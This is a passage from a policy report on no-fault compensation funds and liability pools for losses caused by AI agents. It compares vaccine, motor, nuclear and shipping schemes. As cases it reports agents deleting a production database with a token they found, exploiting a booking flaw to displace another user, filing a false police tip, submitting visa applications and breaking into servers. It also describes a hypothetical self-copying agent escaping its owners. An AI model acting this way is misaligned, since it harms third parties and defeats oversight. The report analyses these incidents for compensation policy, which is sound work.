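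According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the CICP had received 14,760 claims by June 1, 2026, and decided 8,004. It had found 149 eligible and paid 90. Of the 81 payments KFF examined, 60 were for less than $10,000, and a few very large ones made up most of the total of just over $13 million. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

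Most claims failed before anyone weighed the evidence. Of the 7,855 denials, 3,081 were for missing medical records and 2,673 for late filing. Only 1,682 were because the claimant had not met the standard of proof or had not suffered a covered injury. Among those claims and the 149 successful ones, the success rate was about 8 percent. That is still far below the VICP's, and the high burden of proof probably explains a good part of the difference, but the short deadline and the demand for documents led to more denials. Some of the late claimants may not have linked their illness to the vaccine until the one-year deadline had passed. Victims of an agent could easily have the same problem, because an intruder can go unnoticed in a computer system for months.

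### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand has gone much further with an accident scheme that, since 1974, has covered accidental physical injuries to everyone in the country, including visitors, whether the accident happens at work, on the road or at home. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, now runs the scheme, which pays for treatment and up to 80 percent of lost earnings, within a limit. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners fund it, along with general taxation.

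In exchange, injured people cannot sue for compensation for a covered injury. They can still sue for exemplary (punitive) damages, but courts rarely award them.

A scheme this broad removes many arguments about causation. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot in Auckland can claim without finding out who built the robot, or even whether an AI agent was controlling it. But the scheme generally excludes illnesses unrelated to work or medical treatment, and it excludes injuries due mainly to aging. Someone with a painful back may therefore still have to argue about whether a fall or years of wear caused it.

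New Zealand's scheme would do little for most of the known victims of AI agents, because it covers injuries to people but not damage to property. A New Zealand company with 41 compromised servers would get nothing from it, although the company would keep its right to sue. A fund for agent incidents could hardly copy New Zealand by covering all damage to computers from any cause, because AI developers would then pay for ordinary hacking, failed hard drives and spilled drinks. The fund has to separate the damage agents cause from other damage, so it needs rules of proof more like those of the vaccine programs.

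### A table of presumed harms for AI agents

The Vaccine Injury Table works because some injuries are much more common soon after vaccination than at other times. Suppose that 1 person in a million would develop a nerve disorder in any six-week period, but 3 in a million develop it in the six weeks after a shot. Then the shot caused two of every three cases in those six weeks. If the usual rate is *b* and the rate after exposure is *r*, the share of cases due to the exposure is (*r* − *b*) / *r*, provided that the exposure only adds cases and that exposed and unexposed people are otherwise alike. When *r* is more than twice *b*, this share is above one half, so a presumption that the exposure caused the injury is correct more often than not.

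The same calculation shows which presumptions would suit agents. Suppose that a company's database suffers a serious loss of data in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary hours, but in 1 of every 1,000 hours in which an agent is editing it. Agents would then cause 99 percent of the losses that occur while they are editing, so a fund could reasonably presume that an agent caused any particular one. But suppose that 2 percent of all firms suffer a break-in each month, compared with 2.2 percent of firms whose websites an agent has visited. Agents would then cause only one in eleven of the break-ins at the firms they visited, and a fund that presumed they had caused them all would mostly be paying for break-ins by human criminals.

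These numbers are invented, and the data to replace them hardly exists. Still, they suggest that a table should require a direct record of what the agent did, and not merely evidence that an agent was around at the time. It might start with entries like these:

| Loss | What the claimant must show | Time limit | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered records | A log of an agent's session making the change | During the session | Proof that the records were already damaged |
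| Cost of rebuilding servers after a break-in | Commands on those servers that match an agent's activity | Rebuilding starts within 90 days of discovery | Proof that the work repaired an older, unrelated break-in |
| Unauthorized payment | A payment order from an agent's session | Within 24 hours of the agent gaining access | Proof that the account holder approved it |

For other losses, the claimant would need to meet something like the off-table test for vaccines: a plausible account of how an agent could cause such damage, evidence that it did so in this case, and timing that fits. A firm that lost customers after an agent spread false rumors about it would probably have to take this route, because customers leave for many reasons.

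### Logs and agent identifiers

Victims can supply some of the evidence themselves. Hugging Face concluded from its own log that an agent system had carried out the July break-in. A fund that required proof only that an agent caused the damage could have accepted a claim without waiting for OpenAI to come forward.

The owner of a single hijacked account would have a harder time. That person may see only that someone logged in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. The logs that would settle the matter belong to the account provider and to the agent's developer or deployer. If the fund required claimants to supply those logs, it would probably deny many claims for missing records, as the CICP did.

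Agent identifiers could help. These are codes that agents present to every service they contact and that an authorized body can trace to the deployer, like a license plate. If the purchasing agent in the earlier example had carried one, the supplier's supplier could have copied the code from its log and sent it to the fund. Identifiers would work well for accidents by agents that are otherwise behaving normally, but badly for break-ins, because an agent using stolen credentials appears to be the account's real owner, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the code.

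The vaccine table contains a useful rule for cases where the source of an illness was not identified. Measles can come from the weakened virus in a vaccine or from the ordinary virus, and a laboratory can often tell which. If a test finds the vaccine strain in a patient with a weakened immune system, the illness counts whenever it began, but if the test finds another strain, it does not count. If there was no test, or the result was unclear, the illness counts if it began within 12 months of the vaccination.

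An AI fund could treat logs in the same way. A clear match to an agent would establish the claim, and a clear match to a human intruder would end it. If the logs were missing or unclear, the claimant could rely on a weaker presumption based on timing and the kind of damage. The fund could also help with the search by requiring every developer that pays into it to check its records against the address and time of the login, which the owner of the hijacked account would report. If a developer had failed to keep the records, the fund could presume that they would have supported the claim, which would give developers a good reason to keep them.

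Such searches would not find agents that run on private computers, and they would cost money. But developers can do them, as Anthropic's search of its own logs showed.

### Tran's proposal for regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules so that selected firms can test new products under supervision. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme for people harmed by AI systems during such tests. Firms in sandboxes usually remain liable for harm to third parties, but Tran argues that this is not enough, because the relaxed rules can narrow victims' legal remedies, responsibility for an opaque system is hard to assign, and some harms are too widespread for one company to put right.

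Tran gives four reasons for the scheme. The state designs and supervises the sandbox, so it helps create the risk and owes something to the people who bear it. Victims would not have to prove fault inside a system they cannot inspect. Small firms, especially in poorer countries, would face lower costs. The public might also trust the tests more if there were a clear way for victims to get compensation when a test went wrong.

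The argument about the state's responsibility is the strongest of these, but it applies only where the state has approved the test. OpenAI's July test was not part of a regulatory sandbox, so Tran's scheme would have paid Hugging Face nothing. Causation should also be much easier to establish in a sandbox than elsewhere, an advantage Tran does not mention, because the regulator knows which agents are running and can require complete logs as a condition of entry. This makes a sandbox a good place to try out a table of presumed harms.

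Funding is the weak point of Tran's proposal for a publicly funded scheme. Tran cites vaccine programs as the model, but a tax on vaccines funds the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program is a closer match because it depends on money from Congress, but it is a less encouraging example. If taxpayers covered harm from sandbox tests, firms would save money by joining the sandbox and would then have less reason to be careful. Charging a fee for each test would reduce both problems, but it would also reduce the relief for small firms. Tran leaves open how the state and industry should divide the cost, and whether the scheme should replace lawsuits or supplement them.

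### What lawsuits reveal

Victims who gave up the right to sue would also lose the chance to obtain a developer's internal documents, and the public might never learn that the developer had ignored warnings. In the VICP, for example, the manufacturer is not a party to the case, and what it knew does not affect the award. A no-fault fund for AI agents could have paid every victim of the July incident without finding out that OpenAI's staff had received an alert and let the test continue.

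But lawsuits are not a reliable source of such information. Most settle before trial, often on confidential terms, and many victims of AI agents would never sue. The details about the alert came from OpenAI's own report. A waiver would also bind only the victims who signed it, so California's attorney general could still have sued.

One reply to the objection is to let victims choose between the fund and the courts, as Pearl would and as Erdélyi and Erdélyi would. A single lawsuit can expose documents that matter to everyone, so it may be enough for a few victims to refuse the fund's money. But people with small losses will nearly always take it, and they are right to. After an incident with a thousand victims who lost $2,000 each, there might be no lawsuit. The choice also helps less if the law restricts what victims can sue for afterward, as it does for vaccines. The CICP permits lawsuits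 only for willful misconduct, which is difficult to prove without the documents a lawsuit is supposed to uncover.

The fund could publish its findings. A no-fault fund can pay claims without investigating carelessness, so this would require giving it investigators, the power to demand documents, and a duty to report what it found. The United States already separates investigation from compensation after plane crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes the probable cause, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, partly so that companies will cooperate. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which does not publish the reasons for its decisions, is an example to avoid.

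A fund with recourse could do better than either. It would pay the thousand victims without requiring proof of fault, take over their claims, and then sue the developer for $2 million. No individual victim would find it worthwhile to sue, but the fund might, and it could demand the same documents as a private plaintiff. The lawsuit would have to settle who was careless, but the victims would already have their money. The fund would need to publish what it learned and refuse confidential settlements, or the documents could stay hidden.

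Developers would object to paying into a fund while still facing lawsuits. Congress limited lawsuits over vaccines because manufacturers were leaving the market and children needed the vaccines. There is no sign that liability is driving the large AI developers out of business, so they have a much weaker case for the same protection. A fairer concession than immunity would be to reduce the damages a developer owes for an incident by the amount its contributions have already paid toward that incident.

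## Which agent incidents and losses a fund would cover

A compensation fund has to define a covered incident before anyone can estimate what it would cost. A simple draft has four parts:

1. An AI agent acted.
2. Its action went beyond what the affected person had permitted.
3. A third party suffered a loss of a kind that the fund lists.
4. The action caused the loss.

The draft leaves out carelessness because the fund would pay without proof of fault, and it applies even when nobody knows who ran the agent. Incidents from 2026 show problems with every part of the draft.

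### PocketOS and its customers

An AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's page *Jer Crane* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026, and lists Crane, the company's founder, as the deployer.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a password problem stopped it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. This took nine seconds. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were lost too. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old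 copy, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

PocketOS is not a third party, because it chose to use the agent. It may still have trouble collecting insurance. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, points out that cyber policies are written for intrusions, and here a company's own agent used valid credentials. But a fund that covered deployers would insure businesses against their own choice of tools and give them less reason to keep powerful tokens away from agents.

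The rental firms are third parties because, although they had a contract with PocketOS, they did not choose the agent. Crane writes that they had no idea any of this was possible. Even if PocketOS's terms of service said that it uses AI tools, that should not count as the firms' agreement, because any software company could then remove its customers from the fund's protection by adding a sentence that few of them would read. Only people who knowingly choose to have an agent act for them should lose their claim. The rental firms might also have a contract claim against PocketOS, which the fund could take over after paying them.

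The people waiting at the counter are also third parties, but most of them probably lost only an hour or two. Anyone who paid for a car and did not get one could ask the rental firm for a refund.

The agent was not the only cause of the loss. Crane blames Cursor for weak safeguards, and Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited authority, accepting a deletion without confirmation and storing backups beside the original data. If the fund paid only when an agent was the sole cause, the rental firms would get nothing. The fund should require only that the loss would not have happened without the agent's action. It can pay the victims first and argue with Cursor, Railway, Anthropic and PocketOS afterward about each company's share of the liability.

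Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion. If a fund had paid for the three months of lost records on April 26, it would have compensated the owners for data they were about to get back. A fund would do better to pay for overtime and lost rentals immediately and wait perhaps 30 days before paying for the records.

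### A place in a fitness class

An Australian named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent, also running a Claude model, to book a spot in a popular morning gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the rules allowed. The agent then removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do. Axios says the person lost a place in the class itself.

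The loss was trivial either way, but the case exposes a mistake in the draft. Suppose the agent had followed the rules and booked the last place the moment it became available. Someone else would have missed the class without permitting anything, so the draft might cover that person. A fund should not compensate people for losing to a faster customer, or a shop for losing sales to a rival's pricing agent.

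The gym's permission is the one that matters, because the gym owns the booking system. The agent exceeded that permission by exploiting the flaw, and this caused the displaced person's loss, so that person could claim. Andrew's instructions should make no difference, because the displaced person would have been no better off if he had told the agent to remove someone.

### A false police tip and 20 visa applications

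On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. It had been generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic said it had told the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form ..."

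The police website invites the public to fill in that form, so the agent arguably had permission to use it, but the police had not permitted it to lie. The definition should therefore mention deception separately. It should also mention physical injury, because permission makes little sense as a test when a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian.

One of Anthropic's models also submitted visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The White House told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected bodies and to any Americans who were harmed.

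It is hard to say what loss there was to remedy, because the police tip went to spam and never reached a detective. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact." The police replied that their safeguards had limited the impact but did not make the conduct less serious. Both are probably right. A compensation fund is the wrong response to serious conduct that causes no loss, and regulators can punish it instead.

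Public bodies should still be able to claim, as they can from the US oil spill fund. If detectives had spent 40 hours on the tip at $75 an hour, the city would have lost $3,000. If the tip had named an innocent man and the police had held him for two days, his lost wages and legal bills could have exceeded that. He would also have been a third party, even though the agent never contacted him.

### When someone orders an agent to do harm

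If a criminal tells an agent to wipe a hospital's records, the draft covers the incident. The case for paying is that the hospital suffers the same loss whether or not the agent was following orders, and the criminal is unlikely to pay for it. British law follows the same approach for cars. In *Gardner v Moore* (1984), the House of Lords decided that the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, had to compensate a pedestrian whom an uninsured driver had deliberately run down.

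The argument against paying is the cost. Salangsang cites an FBI count of $893 million in reported US fraud losses involving AI in 2025. That is more than four times what the main US vaccine injury program paid in fiscal 2025, including legal fees. In much of this fraud, people probably used AI only to make deepfakes or write messages, so a fund limited to agents would cover only part of the losses. But criminals will use agents more as agents improve, so a fund meant for accidents could become one for victims of computer crime.

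Excluding deliberate attacks would cost the fund less, but someone would have to prove whether each attack was deliberate. When Hugging Face found the July intruder, it could not tell whether someone had ordered the attack. If victims had to prove that nobody had, they would get nothing whenever the attacker could not be traced. The fund could bear the burden of proof instead, but it would then have to compensate victims of deliberate attacks whenever the criminals had hidden their involvement well enough.

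A separate annual budget for deliberate and untraced attacks seems better than either rule. Victims would not have to prove anything about the attacker's intentions, and a bad year for crime would not use up the money for accidents. The budget would have to be fairly generous, because many of these victims have nobody else to ask. With these changes, the definition of a covered incident becomes:

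1. An AI agent took a harmful step itself, whoever ran it and whatever they intended.
2. In taking that step, it used a system, account or property in a way that the owner had not permitted, deceived someone, or physically injured someone.
3. A person, firm or public body that had not knowingly chosen to have the agent act for it suffered a loss of a listed kind.
4. The loss would not have happened without the agent's step.

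### Agents with no obvious payer

Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The candidates include the business, the cloud provider and the model's developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives a harder, cross-border example, in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and the chatbot gives out wrong information. The firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

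A victim of such an agent could claim from a fund without settling any of this. Deciding who should pay into the fund is harder. Strict liability for developers could curtail open-source AI, as Kahn warns, because a developer cannot supervise what strangers do with a downloaded model. But if open-weight developers pay nothing, the fund will have a gap in its contributions, like the one the oil spill fund has for oil sands.

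An agent might also have no owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent called Lucy that starts in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop. Lucy moves some money into a crypto wallet that only it can open, rents a server and copies itself there. Nobody has documented such a system, but Lopez argues that no current technology prevents one. California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI owned the agents, but nobody could usefully sue Lucy.

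The revised definition covers harm caused by Lucy without a special rule, because it does not depend on finding an owner. If the teenager came forward and claimed for damage to the laptop, the fund could refuse because the teenager chose to run the agent.

The Motor Insurers' Bureau is a useful model for paying claims from AI agent incidents. Every insurer that sells compulsory motor insurance in Britain must join it and pay a levy, so insured drivers pay for the uninsured through slightly higher premiums. When the driver is known but uninsured, the victim normally sues, and the bureau pays what the court awards and can then pursue the driver. When nobody can trace the driver, the bureau investigates and decides the claim itself.

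An AI fund would have to depart from this model in a few ways, including on proof of fault. The bureau requires evidence that the driver was at fault even when the driver is untraced. A witness to a crash can often provide that evidence, but nobody could provide it for an unknown deployer.

The bureau also tries to prevent fraud. It pays for property damage by an unidentified vehicle only if the accident also caused a significant injury, because someone who backs into a wall could blame a car that drove away. An AI fund that copied this rule would reject nearly every known loss, since agents have mostly damaged computers rather than injured people. But the fund would still need to guard against fraud, because a firm that deleted its own records could blame an agent that nobody can find. It could instead ask for a prompt report and the kind of log evidence that a table of presumed harms would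 require.

The levy would be harder to defend too. Most British drivers are insured, so covering the rest costs each of them little, but nobody knows what share of harmful agents will come from firms that pay into a fund. Developers that sell access to their models would reasonably object to paying for harm caused by models their competitors give away. The fund could also collect from cloud companies, since many untraceable agents will run on rented computers.

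### Lost data, lost income, privacy and distress

Most of the losses agents have caused so far are what lawyers call pure financial loss, which is money lost without injury to the claimant's own body or property. If an excavator cuts a power cable, a café that must close for the day usually cannot recover its lost sales from the excavator's owner. Courts fear that such claims would never end, because the café's suppliers also lose money, and so do their suppliers.

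The new EU product liability directive is similarly narrow. It covers destroyed data only if the owner did not use it professionally, and neither pure financial loss nor a breach of privacy is enough for a claim on its own. A fund with those limits would be of little use to the car-rental firms.

An AI fund could instead cover pure financial loss, as the oil spill fund does, but limit who can claim. It would pay only the owner of a system or record that the agent damaged and businesses that relied directly on it. The rental firms that relied on PocketOS's database could claim for canceled rentals, but a hotel could not claim for losing a guest who was unable to get a car. This limit is somewhat arbitrary, but the fund could not predict its costs without one.

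The fairest measure of lost data is usually the cost of reconstruction. An owner who can rebuild a customer list for $8,000 should get $8,000, even if the list helped earn far more. But some data cannot be rebuilt. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent wiping a finished season from a production server. The producers had given the agent access, so they would probably count as deployers. A broadcaster that had already sold advertising for the show would be a third party, and the fund would need to value its lost income instead.

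Privacy losses are harder to cover because the victim may not have lost any money. In two of the four accounts that OpenAI's agents entered in July, they only read the contents. The fund could easily pay for practical costs, such as replacing identity documents or monitoring for fraud. But if an agent copied 10 million people's records and the fund paid each person $100 for the exposure alone, it would owe $1 billion, mostly to people who would never notice any effect.

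A short list of fixed payments would be more affordable. The fund might pay $1,000 to someone whose medical records an agent had published, and nothing to someone whose email address it had only read. It could pay for distress only if the person had a diagnosis or had been through an unusually serious event, such as a wrongful arrest. Some people with real distress would get nothing under this rule, but they could still sue unless the fund required them to waive that right.

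### Minimum claims and limits

A claim for a lost place in a fitness class might be worth $20 and cost the fund $200 to process, so a minimum is sensible. The fund could use either a threshold or a deductible. With a $500 threshold, someone who lost $490 would get nothing and someone who lost $510 would get the full $510, so people just below the threshold would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. With a $500 deductible, someone who lost $510 would get $10. A deductible gives victims less reason to inflate small claims, but it reduces every payment by $500.

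If the fund covered only losses above a minimum, a developer could avoid paying for many small ones. Anthropic's October report included cases in which its models had bypassed requirements for tokens or fees, according to The Straits Times. Suppose an agent avoided a $2 fee on each of 50,000 websites. No owner would file a claim, but the losses would total $100,000. The developer's logs would show which websites the agent had visited, so the fund could bill the developer and pay the owners without asking them for anything.

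Victims with their own insurance should generally use it before they claim from the fund. Salangsang warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 that applies to AI. If such a company lost $2 million to a stranger's agent, the fund would consider a claim for the remaining $1.5 million. It should not reimburse the insurer for the first $500,000, because contributors would then be paying for a risk the insurer had already charged for.

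The effect of a per-incident limit depends on what counts as one incident. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake. Suppose a faulty update makes coding agents delete data at 10,000 firms, which lose an average of $50,000 each, or $500 million in total. If the fund treats this as one incident with a limit of $100 million, each firm gets 20% of its loss. If it treats this as 10,000 incidents, every firm is entitled to full payment, but the fund may run out of money.

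Counting all losses from the same fault as one incident is safer for the fund. The fund could reduce the effect on victims with small losses by paying the first $10,000 of each loss in full before dividing what is left. In this example, those payments would use up the entire $100 million, so a firm that lost $10,000 would recover all of it and one that lost $200,000 would recover 5 percent.

### Victims in other countries

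An agent in California can delete records in Kenya as easily as records in Oakland. Tran expects cross-border harm to become more common as companies in many countries build on the same few models. A victim in another country would have to work out which country's courts and law applied, and might live somewhere with weak courts and little insurance.

Separate treaties on nuclear liability left gaps in coverage. The Paris Convention of 1960 set up one liability system for Western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 created another. Until the late 1980s the two operated independently, so an accident in a Paris Convention country did not automatically create liability for damage in a Vienna Convention country. Governments also argued about whether careful countries should pay for others' mismanagement. Tran expects similar disputes over AI, including over what counts as an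 AI incident.

The COVID-19 vaccine program Covax is a more encouraging precedent. It included a no-fault compensation scheme for people in poorer countries, and Tran notes that the scheme also covered conflict zones and states without a working legal or insurance system. Donors financed it through a small charge on each dose, so patients were protected even if their own government had not set up a fund.

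Tran does not propose a particular design for AI, but the same principle would work for agents whose developers contribute. Their contributions would pay for harm anywhere in the world. For other agents, including untraceable ones, the fund would cover only victims in participating countries:

| | Victim in a participating country | Victim elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from a contributing developer | Fund pays | Fund pays |
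| Agent from a non-contributing developer, or an untraceable agent | Fund pays, as for an uninsured driver | Fund does not pay |

A Kenyan firm could claim for damage caused by OpenAI's agents if OpenAI contributed to the fund, even if no Kenyan company did. It could not claim for damage caused by an anonymous agent such as Lucy unless Kenya had joined the fund. This would be unfair to the Kenyan firm, but without this rule, contributors in a few countries would have to pay for damage caused by every anonymous agent in the world.

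Governments would need a realistic way to join the fund. The Paris Convention requires at least €700 million of private cover, and Tran warns that similar minimums for AI could exclude countries with little capital. A country with no large AI developer could instead join by charging a small fee on AI services sold there and helping the fund obtain logs from local companies.

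## Pools in which firms cover each other's losses

A fund that collects all its money in advance could run out after a single large incident. It can raise more through a retrospective premium, a contribution members owe only after a large loss. US nuclear operators have had such an arrangement since the 1970s, and shipowners since the nineteenth century.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act limits what a reactor's owner can owe the public after an accident, but requires the industry to have that much money available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the amounts as of July 2025.

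A reactor owner must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, however many reactors the site has. The only seller, a pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers, charged an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family forced out of its house by one could not claim on its home insurance.

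If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all the reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool consists of 94 operating reactors and one closed reactor, San Onofre Unit 1 in California. If a court finds that this money may not cover the claims, owners can owe up to 5 percent more.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | | $0.5 billion |
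| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | about $16.3 billion |

Nobody has ever had to pay one of these retrospective premiums. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no accident has cost more than the private insurance could cover, and the most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. The second layer is therefore untested, and it would pay slowly. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, which would bring in about $2.3 billion annually, so the pool would need more than six years to collect everything. The annual limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but victims would have to wait unless someone lent the pool the money.

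Once payments pass 15 percent of the pool, a federal court has to approve a plan that sets priorities. This should keep the first claimants from using up money that people who fall ill years later will need.

Price-Anderson also channels liability, which means that one party bears all of it. The reactor's owner has to pay the damages courts award to the public, even if a supplier's defective valve caused the accident. Victims don't need to work out which company to blame, and insurers don't need to cover both an owner and a dozen suppliers for the same accident.

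The owner also waives most of its legal defenses, including the argument that it took reasonable care, but only after a release of radiation severe enough to count as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. If an AI fund set a similarly demanding threshold, a rule that is generous to victims could end up never applying.

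The owner's liability is limited to the pool's total funds, about $16.3 billion. If damage exceeds that amount, Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The limit rises with inflation and falls as reactors leave the pool. If 20 left, it would fall by about $3.3 billion, although an accident at one of the remaining reactors would do just as much damage.

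Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the second layer. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. The exemption makes some sense because a small reactor contains less radioactive material. An AI developer's size is a poorer guide to the damage its agents could do, so an exemption for small developers would be harder to justify.

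A firm that promises to pay later may also lack the money when payment is due. GAO's 2004 report *Nuclear Regulation* examined reactors owned by limited liability companies, whose debts their parent companies do not ordinarily have to pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires every owner to show that it could pay its retrospective premium, for example with a bond or a letter of credit. An AI pool would need the same rule, since a developer could easily put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with no assets.

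### How Japan paid for Fukushima

Japanese law also makes the operator alone liable, without proof of negligence, but it sets no limit on what the operator owes. When the tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, operators needed financial cover of only 120 billion yen per site ($800 million at 150 yen to the dollar). For earthquakes and tsunamis, this cover came from a contract with the government instead of a private insurer. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which had two nuclear plants on that coast, has received 188.9 billion yen under these contracts (TEPCO, 2026).

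Its compensation bill has been about 62 times as large, with 11.74 trillion yen ($78 billion) paid by July 31, 2026. TEPCO's progress report *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026) divides this into 4.01 trillion yen for individuals, 7.57 trillion for businesses and similar claimants (including decontamination costs), and a small remainder of provisional payments.

TEPCO could not have paid this on its own. In August 2011, the Japanese parliament passed the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 2011), which created a state-backed facility to help the company. The government gives the facility special bonds, which the facility cashes as TEPCO needs money. The facility passes the money to TEPCO as grants, and TEPCO pays the victims. TEPCO and the other nuclear companies then make yearly contributions, which go toward repaying the government.

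By July 2026 the grants had reached 11.55 trillion yen, more than 98 percent of the compensation. TEPCO was then making its 171st request for money, and it announced another round of assistance on November 25.

Some money reached victims fairly early. Electricity Forum's *TEPCO establishes compensation plan*, from May 2011, describes initial payouts of 50 billion yen to about 80,000 evacuees, or roughly $4,000 each. The main payments began that October, seven months after the accident, according to TEPCO's *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026), a report to a government committee. TEPCO is still paying claims, including another 44 billion yen between the end of May and the end of July 2026, and has promised not to reject late claims merely because the legal deadline has passed.

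The lawsuits also continue. On September 2, 2026, an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay a total of about 90 million yen to 103 of 221 plaintiffs in a case over evacuations. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that the court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence but did not hold the government responsible.

The other nuclear companies had not caused the Fukushima accident, and before 2011 they had no agreement to pay for one another's accidents. Eleven companies, including TEPCO, now contribute every year. In *Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident Compensation*, written for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, Matsukubo found that the facility and the economy ministry cut these contributions by 29.3 billion yen in fiscal year 2021 without explaining why. Matsukubo argues that citizens are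 paying more as a result. If a government decides who pays only after a disaster, the companies can keep bargaining over their shares for years. A pool whose members have already agreed on their shares should have less of this problem.

Fukushima's victims got their money because the state advanced it and left repayment for later, not because liability was unlimited. The US pool's $16.3 billion would have covered about a fifth of what TEPCO has paid. For an accident like Fukushima, the Congressional Research Service calculates a higher US limit of $47.8 billion, because three reactors released radiation and the owners would owe premiums for each. That would still leave a $30 billion gap for Congress to consider.

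### Shipowners' clubs

Shipowners have much more practice at paying for each other's accidents. In 1854, a British law exposed them to new claims for injuries and property damage, which insurers did not want to cover. Shipowners formed the first mutual club the following year. Twelve of these protection and indemnity clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026).

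The members own their club, which does not aim to make a profit. They pay a contribution, or "call," based on the claims the club expects that year. If claims turn out higher, the club can demand a supplementary call from everyone who was a member that year, including owners who have since left. An AI pool should copy this rule. Otherwise a developer could avoid its share of a competitor's losses by resigning after the incident.

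The clubs share any claim above $10 million among themselves. They also buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for claims of up to $3.1 billion. For larger claims, they can ask their members for more money, up to a total of about $9 billion.

Afroze proposes similar pools for AI, starting with finance, hiring and health care. Vendors of AI systems and firms that use them would have to join above a certain threshold, such as 10,000 employment decisions made by AI a year. Members with better safety practices would pay less. Each pool would cover the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurance would cover anything above that.

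Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could recover what it paid from members that had been negligent or had broken its rules. This would serve victims better than the shipowners' clubs, which exist to protect their members. Club rules usually require a member to pay the victim before the club reimburses it, so the victim of a bankrupt shipowner may get nothing.

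Dividing the pools by industry works less well. OpenAI's July test was not part of finance, hiring or health care, so Hugging Face would have had no pool to claim from. Sharing large losses between industries might not spread the risk much either. A storm that sinks a tanker in the Atlantic does not affect a ferry in Singapore, but a fault in one model could affect both a bank and a hospital that rely on it. Three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by a large group of insurers and AI researchers.

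Afroze also suggests that mutual clubs avoid moral hazard because every member pays when one has a big loss. This seems only partly right. In a club of 100 equal members, a member that causes a $100 million loss pays $1 million of it, so it has less reason to be careful than if it paid the whole amount. The other 99 members have a reason to make it behave, and clubs can raise its fees or refuse to cover it, but they have to know what it is doing. Shipowners can send a surveyor to inspect a hull, while AI developers would be reluctant to show competitors how they test their models.

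### Six developers and a $15 billion layer

Suppose that six developers agree to back a layer of $15 billion, about the size of the nuclear pool's second layer. If all six can pay, each owes $2.5 billion. If the one at fault has gone bankrupt, the other five owe $3 billion each. They could instead insist on a fixed maximum per member, as reactor owners have, and then the victims would bear the shortfall:

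| Developers that cannot pay | What each of the others owes if the pool guarantees $15 billion | What the pool pays if no member owes more than $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
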